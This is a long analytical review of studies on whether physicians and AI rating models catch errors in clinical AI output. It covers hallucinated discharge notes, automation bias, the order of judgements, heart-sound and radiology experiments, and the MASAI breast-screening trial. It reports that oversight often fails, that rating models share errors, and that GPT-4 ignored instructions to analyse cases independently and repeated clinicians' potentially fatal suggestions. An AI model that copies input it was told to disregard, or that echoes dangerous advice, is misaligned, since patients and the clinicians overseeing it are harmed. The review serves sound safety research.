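Errors were easier for the traffic light to flag in this trial than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers wrote them. ChatGPT had not got these cases wrong itself, so there was no particular reason to expect the rating models to get them wrong either. When a model makes its own mistake, the rating models may make it too, either because the case is hard for every model or because the usual textbook description misleads them all in the same way.

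*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. It compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on standard tests. On questions with three wrong options, two models that both err would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They agreed substantially more often than that, and one pair of related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, so choosing raters from three families should help. But more accurate models also shared more errors, so as models improve, the raters may catch more of the easy errors while approving more of the hard ones.

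An error that all three raters made would get a green light, which could be worse for the physician than no light. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a similar kind of reassurance in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions alone, then showed them an AI's answers with the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers. The AI made the errors itself, and the invitation to the study did not mention that there would be any.

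In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Overall, the AI still raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

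Suppose a traffic light affected physicians about as strongly as those citations did. Of 100 wrong recommendations, physicians who had the right answer themselves would reject 92 if the light was red, 35 if it was green and 65 if there was no light. The number rejected then depends on how many of the 100 errors the rating models approve:

| Errors the rating models approve | Errors physicians reject |
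|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 92 |
| 20 of 100 | about 81 |
| 47 of 100 | about 65, the same as with no light |
| 60 of 100 | about 58 |

On these borrowed figures, the light helps if the raters recognise more than about half of the errors. The real break-even point could be quite different, but there will be one wherever a green light makes physicians less careful. To find out whether a system is above it, researchers would have to test the raters on recommendations that ChatGPT got wrong by itself.

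Lange, a critic quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), says that using AI to check AI means "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them". The Pakistani result is evidence against such a general claim, since the ratings did help with planted errors. The criticism is stronger for errors that models share.

A physician would probably share fewer of an AI's errors than a second model would. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from one another's. They propose that a hospital have its clinicians and a candidate AI diagnose the same cases separately, then count how often both are wrong. The audit needs many cases because shared errors can be rare. In their worked example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%, so both would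 be wrong in only 0.7% if their errors were unrelated. At those rates, they calculate that even a pair with unrelated errors would convincingly pass their test in 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000 cases.

### Invented statements and wrong abbreviations

False statements in a longer text are easier to miss than a wrong recommendation, which physicians can weigh against their own diagnosis. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They caught 15.8% of the hallucinations (statements the model had made up), and 13% of the clinicians caught none.

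At that rate, a reviewer would miss about 84 of every 100 invented statements. Someone who flagged one statement in six at random would catch about as many as the reviewer. The participants were early in their careers, and Ashoo points out that experienced specialists might do better.

Clinicians also did no better when the stakes were higher. People often defend light review of routine output by saying that doctors will look harder when a mistake could be dangerous, but looking harder may not help much if the false statement sounds right. A doctor who doesn't know a stated dose is wrong has no reason to look it up, whether the drug is a skin cream or a blood thinner.

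A trial with real patients found that reviewers could be good at catching one kind of error and poor at another. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes how researchers at a children's emergency department randomised 153 children to have their discharge papers either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. Clinicians reviewed and signed the model's drafts. The final analysis covered 59 sets of template-based papers and 58 that began as AI drafts.

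Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 additions (82%) that the model had made without support in the child's record. They corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations (27%) that it had expanded wrongly. With such small numbers, the true rates are uncertain, at roughly 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Doctors use abbreviations with several meanings, such as "PE" for physical examination, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or pulmonary embolism. If a model picks the wrong meaning, the result is still a normal medical phrase where the reader expects one. An unsupported addition is more likely to look strange because it is a new claim about a child whom the clinician may have seen an hour ago. Some clinicians may also have noticed a wrong expansion and thought it too trivial to fix, in which case the 27% understates how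 often they noticed these errors.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left 20 of the 44 errors in place. A hospital that counted only edits would mistake this for careful oversight. Yesil recommends comparing the original drafts with the signed versions to find the remaining errors.

Editing can remove useful material too. In a South Korean study summarised in JUCM, an urgent care journal, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases both from scratch and by editing an AI's draft. The edited notes scored 4.23 for completeness on a five-point scale, above the 4.03 for notes written from scratch but slightly below the 4.34 for the unedited drafts. AMIE's overseers also tended to shorten its notes, so physicians may commonly trim long AI text when they review it.

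### Learning from patients that the AI was wrong

A clinician who accepts wrong advice might still discover the mistake from what happens to patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided, one patient at a time, whether to give an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

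The labels were false, because both groups of patients responded identically. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so its effectiveness was zero. A physician who caught the error would have rated the drug equally effective in both groups.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
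|---|---|---|
| True effectiveness in both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

Following the labels made it harder for physicians to discover that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three untreated for comparison. The physician saw many recoveries after treatment but had little chance to learn how many of those patients would have recovered without it.

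Only part of the error comes from the AI. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported how often treated patients got better, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened without the drug. People also make that mistake without a computer. The gap of about 19 or 20 points between the two groups of patients is a better measure of the labels' effect.

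Even that gap may not be specific to AI, and perhaps any official-looking label would have produced it. The researchers had earlier run the task with members of the public, without attributing the labels to an AI, and found the same pattern. In the new study, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable were not measurably more influenced by it.

DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) calls the physicians' behaviour "professional laziness", which seems unfair. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could be sensible in that position. That is a good reason to follow the labels for the first few patients, but a weaker reason to rate a useless drug at 68 out of 100 after seeing 60 outcomes.

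Vinas told DHInsights that training in critical thinking reduces this kind of illusion and might help. However, Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which medical students who learned "cognitive forcing", a set of deliberate checks on one's own reasoning, made no fewer diagnostic errors. Training might work better if it taught physicians a specific step, such as looking up how untreated patients fare before judging a drug.

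This sort of learning is harder in real clinics because physicians rarely see 60 similar patients in a row or learn each outcome immediately. But it is also easier in some ways, because they can usually draw on the patient's history, test results and their own years of experience with the disease.

### What a reviewer needs to see the error

The studies differ in their participants, tasks and definitions, so their catch rates aren't strictly comparable. They still suggest that reviewers are most likely to catch an error when they can recognize it from the text or their own memory, and less likely when catching it requires knowledge they may not have.

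| Error | What exposes it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition to a child's discharge papers (Yesil) | Memory of the patient, or the record | 18 of 22 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation (Yesil) | Knowing what the original writer meant | 6 of 22 |
| Wrong answer when the physician already had the right one (Chanda and colleagues) | The physician's own knowledge | 31 of 48 |
| Invented statement in medical information (Ashoo) | Independent knowledge, or looking it up | 15.8% |
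| Question that the AI never asked | Noticing the gap, then asking the patient | Not measured in these studies |

Errors are probably easiest to catch in notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, so a reader can spot it without knowing the patient. The review warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. It also cites a simulation in which editing each AI draft took 4.5 minutes on average. In a clinic like Penda's, where a team may see five or six patients an hour, that would be over a third of the time for each visit.

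Clinicians' edits in everyday use fit this pattern. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often corrected names, doses and details of tests, and spent effort moving text under the right headings or cutting repetition. A doctor who has just prescribed 5 mg will notice a note that says 50 mg. Because the edits show only what clinicians looked for and found, they can't be used to estimate how much clinicians overlooked.

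A fluent draft can be harder to check than a clumsy one, even if it contains fewer errors. Current models rarely produce obvious nonsense, so more of the remaining errors will look like plausible phrases or confident conclusions. Citations are meant to let readers verify a claim, but a cited passage may concern the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably distinguish such passages from ones that supported the answer.

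Missing questions are even harder to catch, because only the patient can supply the answer. The catch rates in the table all concern wrong statements or recommendations by an AI, so they can't be applied to red flags that an interview failed to uncover. The rate for those could well be lower.

One remedy is to have the AI ask more clarifying questions. This leaves fewer gaps for a reviewer to notice, and may be more practical than training reviewers to notice them. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that a framework for clinical AI raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%.

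### Planted errors and pretend patients

In both Pakistani trials, physicians given flawed advice saw errors in half of their cases. Sánchez raises a related concern about a mammogram experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were false. If real tools err less often, such experiments will overstate the average harm.

This is a good objection to the headline scores. The adjusted first-diagnosis gap of 18.3 points came from errors in half the cases, which implies a loss of about 37 points per flawed case. If an AI erred in one case in 20, the same physicians would lose about 1.8 points overall. The benefit of the 19 correct recommendations might easily outweigh that loss.

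The objection applies less to the catch rate, which is measured only on cases where the AI is wrong. Still, the catch rate could be lower when errors are rarer. A physician has reason to grow suspicious when every second recommendation is bad, but may stop checking after reading 200 good ones in a row. The radiologists who used the embolism software may have stopped checking by their second year.

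AI tools can also have high error rates when experimenters don't plant the errors. The Spanish assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of 260 consultations (38%) on cases that Cusacovich and colleagues had chosen for their difficulty. In Kornblith (2025), *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, GPT-4 summarized 100 real emergency visits. Of the summaries, 42% contained invented material and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Both studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

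Most of GPT-4's errors were minor. They averaged 0.57 on a potential-harm scale that ran to 7, and only three reached the level of possible permanent harm. Experimenters plant errors that matter, so the errors in their cases are unusually serious as well as unusually numerous. If clinicians catch serious errors more readily, these experiments should overstate their vigilance. But the *npj Digital Medicine* result suggests that seriousness makes little difference, at least for junior clinicians.

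Nobody gets hurt if a participant accepts a wrong answer in a simulated case, so participants may take less care than they would with a patient. But they also work without interruptions and often with more time. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, while the specialists in the Chinese trial by Tao and colleagues spent about three or four minutes on a whole consultation.

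The discharge trial avoids both problems because the errors were the model's own and the patients were real children. Its results are also the most reassuring about harm. Families understood both kinds of discharge papers equally well, and none of the 117 final records had a discrepancy that reviewers rated as seriously consequential. Only 58 of those records were AI-drafted, however, so the true rate of such discrepancies in AI-drafted records could still be as high as about 5%. Clinicians let many small errors through, but because no seriously consequential ones remained in the final records, the trial can't show how a dangerous error gets past a reviewer.

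## Who answers first: trials of the order in which physician and AI give their opinions

Trials with clinicians have given little support to the idea that physicians catch more of an AI's errors when they record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. The idea is plausible, because physicians who have already worked through a case can compare the AI's answer with their own and should be harder to mislead. It would also be easy to adopt, since a clinic would only need to change the order of the two steps.

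### Cognitive forcing

Recording a diagnosis first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people as they make a decision so that they think the problem through. Medicine used such interruptions before AI, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor pauses to reconsider a case. Unlike these interruptions, the lessons that failed to reduce medical students' errors in the 2014 trial tried to change habits in advance.

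In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with AI advice on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

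When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately repeated its mistake 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the three forcing designs. People picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Forcing made no difference to accuracy over all the meals, and people tended to prefer the designs that protected them less. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so we can't conclude that answering first was what helped.

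In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Radiologists who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's, and they found the AI less useful.

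This is a problem for the theory, because general resistance to advice isn't the same as good judgement about it. Suppose a physician alone is right in a share *h* of cases and the AI in a share *a*. When they disagree, the physician switches to the AI's answer with probability *f*, whether or not the AI is right. Then:

*Final accuracy = h + f(a − h)*

If the physician is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, a physician who switches to the AI's answer in half of their disagreements (*f* = 0.5) ends up right 80% of the time. If deciding first lowers *f* to 0.3, accuracy falls to 76%. With an AI that is right only 50% of the time, the same change raises accuracy from 60% to 64%. Switching less often helps when the AI is less accurate than the physician and hurts when it is more accurate. Deciding first can help in both situations only if it makes physicians more selective, so that they reject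 wrong advice more often than right advice.

Physicians who decide first still learn from an AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five junior endocrinologists diagnose difficult cases and then reconsider them with an AI's output. When a doctor was wrong and the AI suggested something else, the doctor switched to the right diagnosis in 35% to 47% of cases. The AI's first choice was right in 57% of cases and the doctors' in 35%, so the doctors would probably have benefited from switching more often, despite occasionally adopting the AI's mistakes.

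### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in a trial of 70 US physicians using a specially prompted version of GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. In the AI-first group, physicians could read the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the physician-first group, they answered using ordinary resources such as Google or UpToDate, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then kept or revised their answers.

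In both groups, the AI could also produce a comparison of the two analyses that listed agreements and disagreements and criticised each diagnosis.

| Condition | Average score | Whose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources | 75% | First answers of the 43 physician-first participants |
| AI second | 82% | The same participants' final answers |
| AI first | 85% | Final answers of the 27 AI-first participants |
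| AI alone | 87% | 30 of the AI's own analyses from the AI-first group |

The 75% and 82% figures come from the same people on the same cases, before and after they saw the AI's output, so the rise includes whatever they would have gained from a second look alone. They also knew they could revise their first answers, so they may have put less effort into them.

The paper gives the AI-alone score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The abstract's figure is probably the rounded median, which the discussion gives as 89.5%. The physicians' scores are averages, so 87% is the fairer comparison. By that figure, the AI scored slightly higher than both groups, but not significantly.

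After adjustment, the AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the physician-first group (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial doesn't establish which order is better, but it makes a large overall advantage for having physicians decide first unlikely. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. This difference was statistically significant, but it was a secondary result from a simpler test that didn't account for each physician having done several cases.

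These results are roughly what the formula predicts for an AI that outscores the physicians. They provide little evidence about protection from AI errors, because the researchers added none deliberately and the AI was usually right.

After physicians in the physician-first group consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases (8%) and rose in 52. Eleven of the 12 drops were one point on a four-point scale. Similar harm may have occurred in the AI-first group, but it couldn't be counted because those physicians had recorded no earlier answer. This is a practical argument for having physicians decide first, even if it doesn't improve accuracy, since a hospital that keeps both answers can measure how often consulting the AI improves or worsens decisions.

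### When the AI copies the physician

The AI in the physician-first group had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues noticed that it often failed to do so, and checked a sample of 58 encounters. The AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of physician-first encounters. When the researchers paired physicians' answers with analyses the AI had written without seeing them, the analysis included all three diagnoses in only 3%.

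The researchers thought of this check only after reading the transcripts, and the sample covered just two of the six cases. But the difference between 14 of 29 and 1 of 29 is large. It probably arose because the physicians pasted in the case and their answers together. A language model's output depends on everything in its input, including any part it is told to disregard.

A second opinion copied from the physician can reinforce a mistake. Suppose a physician diagnoses muscle strain in the man with a spinal abscess, and the AI's "independent" list includes muscle strain because the physician wrote it. The physician would take this as confirmation. The AI listed five diagnoses, so it could still have included an abscess, but the agreement on muscle strain would make the physician less likely to take the abscess seriously.

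Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this influence using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. A clinician's list that lacked the correct diagnosis made the models an average of 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and practically zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Lists that contained the correct diagnosis raised inclusion by 20.4 points, though some of that increase came from models copying the answer.

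GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, while the most resistant version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Newer models that reason at length before answering generally did better, so the 48% in the trial may overstate the problem with current systems. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in most runs cut the average repetition rate for potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped.

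A more direct solution would be to have the software send the model only the case, save its analysis, and reveal it after the physician has answered. Neither could then copy the other's first opinion.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 participants in Germany classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance. They told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the experiment was 90% on the first ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

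Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The participants who judged first also gave unaided answers, whose accuracy did not decline significantly, so the sounds had not become much harder. The AI was leading people to give wrong answers where they could have been right alone. Participants working with the AI never outperformed both the AI and unaided listeners. They did worse than the AI in the first block, and in the other three they did better than the AI but worse than unaided listeners.

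Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it when the researchers asked an open question afterwards, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although it had just been wrong ten times in a row.

People can adapt to a failing AI under some conditions. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), a sudden drop in AI quality during a move-choosing task caused performance to fall sharply and then partly recover.

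In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The theory predicts the opposite, that people who judge first will cope better with a failing AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants may have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers fell, although their accuracy did not.

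The design of the last block could have made this worse. Each question had only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one, so it contradicted every correct judgement and agreed with every mistake. Participants had no patients to follow up, and the AI's agreement was their closest substitute for feedback. Someone who trusted a 96% accurate AI would conclude that their own hearing was at fault.

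The reversal may also be partly due to chance. The two groups differed by 12.5 points in the last block, or about one sound in ten, but individual scores varied enough that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 27. The significant result was the change in the gap between the groups across the four blocks. Over the whole experiment the groups did about equally well, so the people who judged first had probably done slightly better in earlier blocks.

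The experiment has other limitations. Eighteen of the 48 participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience did not seem to affect the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that the system was broken, so it is hard to tell how much this mismatch affected the results. Real systems are also unlikely to go from 90% accuracy to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower decline would presumably be even harder to notice. The experiment is decent evidence that deciding first doesn't reliably protect people from a broken AI, but weak evidence that it makes them more vulnerable.

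### Suggestions during the consultation

An AI can also advise while the physician is still forming a view. Cusacovich and colleagues tested a voice assistant in Spain that did this, suggesting diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do. Comparing the consultations where doctors could see its suggestions with those where the suggestions were hidden gives an estimate of how selective the doctors were.

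| AI's leading suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it: hidden | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it: visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Seeing the assistant's suggestion increased doctors' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 16 points when it was wrong. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that the doctors could tell good suggestions from bad. If the assistant helped, it was probably because its suggestions were right more often than wrong.

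The assistant helped mostly on difficult cases. On the hardest quarter of cases, accuracy (a correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three) was 44 points higher with the assistant, while on the easiest quarter it was 8 points lower. The researchers defined difficulty by how often unassisted doctors failed, which exaggerates both figures. A case that unassisted doctors got wrong by bad luck counts as hard, and assisted doctors then seem to do better on it. Still, a distracting suggestion could plausibly do harm when the doctor already knows the answer.

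The unassisted doctors also had no reference material, which most doctors could consult at work. The assistant's advantage over ordinary practice may therefore be smaller than the trial suggests. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

Like AI Consult, the assistant could help doctors catch a missed warning sign before the patient leaves. But Cusacovich and colleagues scored the doctors' diagnoses and did not measure whether the prompts led them to ask about warning signs.

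### Does an explanation help physicians find the error?

Showing the AI's reasoning might help physicians tell good advice from bad. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

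| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | How often radiologists' answers matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the top choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's mistakes, but their data give reasons to doubt this. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. They also accepted correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the reasoning was faulty and 91% when it was sound, although radiologists who were checking the steps should have been more suspicious of faulty reasoning.

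Some of the gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. In an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was either right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the list. That analysis leaves out many of the informative cases, and another that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The format may have some benefit of its own, but the trial doesn't establish how it works.

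The warning about lists seems more useful. A list of five diagnoses can look complete, so a physician may choose among them without asking what is missing. If a list for back pain contains four kinds of strain and a slipped disc, its length may make the physician less likely to think of an infection. However, GPT-4 gave only a few wrong diagnoses in each format, and not all on the same cases, so some of the difference between formats could be due to which cases it got wrong.

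Citations may make physicians more likely to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues found that when physicians thought a cited passage supported the AI, they adopted its correct answers more often (77% versus 34%), but they also gave up more of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong.

### Structured disagreement

Everett and colleagues tried to make physicians more selective by showing them a comparison of the two analyses, which drew their attention to the points in dispute. They credit this collaborative design for much of the improvement, partly because an earlier trial on the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary access to GPT-4. But 32% of the participants in that earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs, so familiarity could explain some of the difference.

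Their trial also had no group that saw the AI's answer without a comparison available. The AI-first participants could choose whether to look at the comparison. The software was supposed to show it automatically to the physician-first participants, but failed to in 10% of their cases. The AI-first group scored at least as well, which suggests the comparison wasn't the main source of the improvement.

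The evidence for all three remedies is thin. Deciding first made experts in the veterinary study agree with the AI less, but no trial here showed that it made them better at telling right advice from wrong. Accuracy was higher with step-by-step reasoning, at least partly because the AI's answers were better. Structured disagreement has improved scores only when combined with other measures. A fair test of structured disagreement would give physicians the same independent AI answers, mark the disagreements in half of them, and include enough wrong answers to measure how often physicians reject them.

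## Breast screening: AI that decides how many radiologists read a scan

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms need both readers. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the trial met its safety target for missed cancers. MASAI followed the women for two years, long enough to count cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which few studies of AI oversight have done.

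### One reader or two

Double reading exists because a single reader overlooks some cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But it also doubles the number of readings, nearly all of them of healthy breasts, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

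In MASAI, a computer randomly assigned women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading after their usual mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to read the image before turning on the marks. The program labelled the riskiest 1% or so of mammograms "extra high risk", and radiologists were supposed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

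The AI therefore replaced the second radiologist for about 92% of women. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman, and could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| AI risk score | Radiologists | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
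|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The program was clearly good at sorting, although the table leaves out any cancers that the radiologists also missed.

The MASAI team tried to make use of automation bias, which researchers usually treat as something to limit. They expected radiologists to be less inclined to recall a woman over a doubtful shadow if they knew the AI had rated her mammogram low-risk, and to look harder if it had scored 10. But a low score could also make a radiologist less likely to spot a cancer that the AI has underrated, and low-scoring mammograms get no second reader.

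### Why the trial counted interval cancers

The number of cancers that screening detects is a poor measure of safety by itself, because it doesn't include the ones that screening missed. It can also rise because screening finds more tumours that grow too slowly to ever harm the woman, which makes the programme look better while causing unnecessary treatment.

MASAI's main outcome was instead the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. For women who had reached their last scheduled screening, the trial counted cancers diagnosed in the following two years. Even if neither the AI nor the radiologist flagged a woman's mammogram, she may later find a lump and see a doctor, who diagnoses the cancer. In the Boston study of AMIE, by contrast, a warning sign that both the AI and its supervisor missed could go unrecorded.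 Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so they matter more to patients.

Some interval cancers grow quickly after the screening, and others don't show up on a mammogram at all, so not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82. The rate of interval cancers therefore overstates the number of errors. But because MASAI assigned women at random, both groups should have had similar numbers of unavoidable interval cancers, so the comparison between them is still fair.

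### What MASAI found

The figures below come from two reports on the full trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers detection, recalls and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the follow-up. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

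| Measure | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | 1.09 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | 1.00 |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
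| False alarms among recalls | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |

The researchers tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers after weighing the risk of extra cancers against the work saved. The whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates, with AI versus without, therefore had to lie below 1.20. Its upper end was 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the criterion. The interval ranges from about six fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women with AI-supported reading to about three more.

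Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These two differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

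The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it came from finding cancers that would not have shown up as interval cancers within the follow-up. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 (80.5%) for the AI group and 262 out of 355 (73.8%) for the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, 93, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338 out of 431).

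Many of the 76 extra cancers were probably ones that double reading would have found at the next round, and finding them earlier may well help. Some may have been harmless, but Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, since 53 were invasive and none of the ones confined to the milk ducts was low-grade. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is good evidence that this AI, with these radiologists, can take over most second readings without a large increase in missed cancers. How well the result would transfer to other settings is less certain, because all the reading took place at one centre, with one AI and one make of mammography machine, and nearly all the radiologists had more than five years' experience.

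### An earlier experiment with false suggestions

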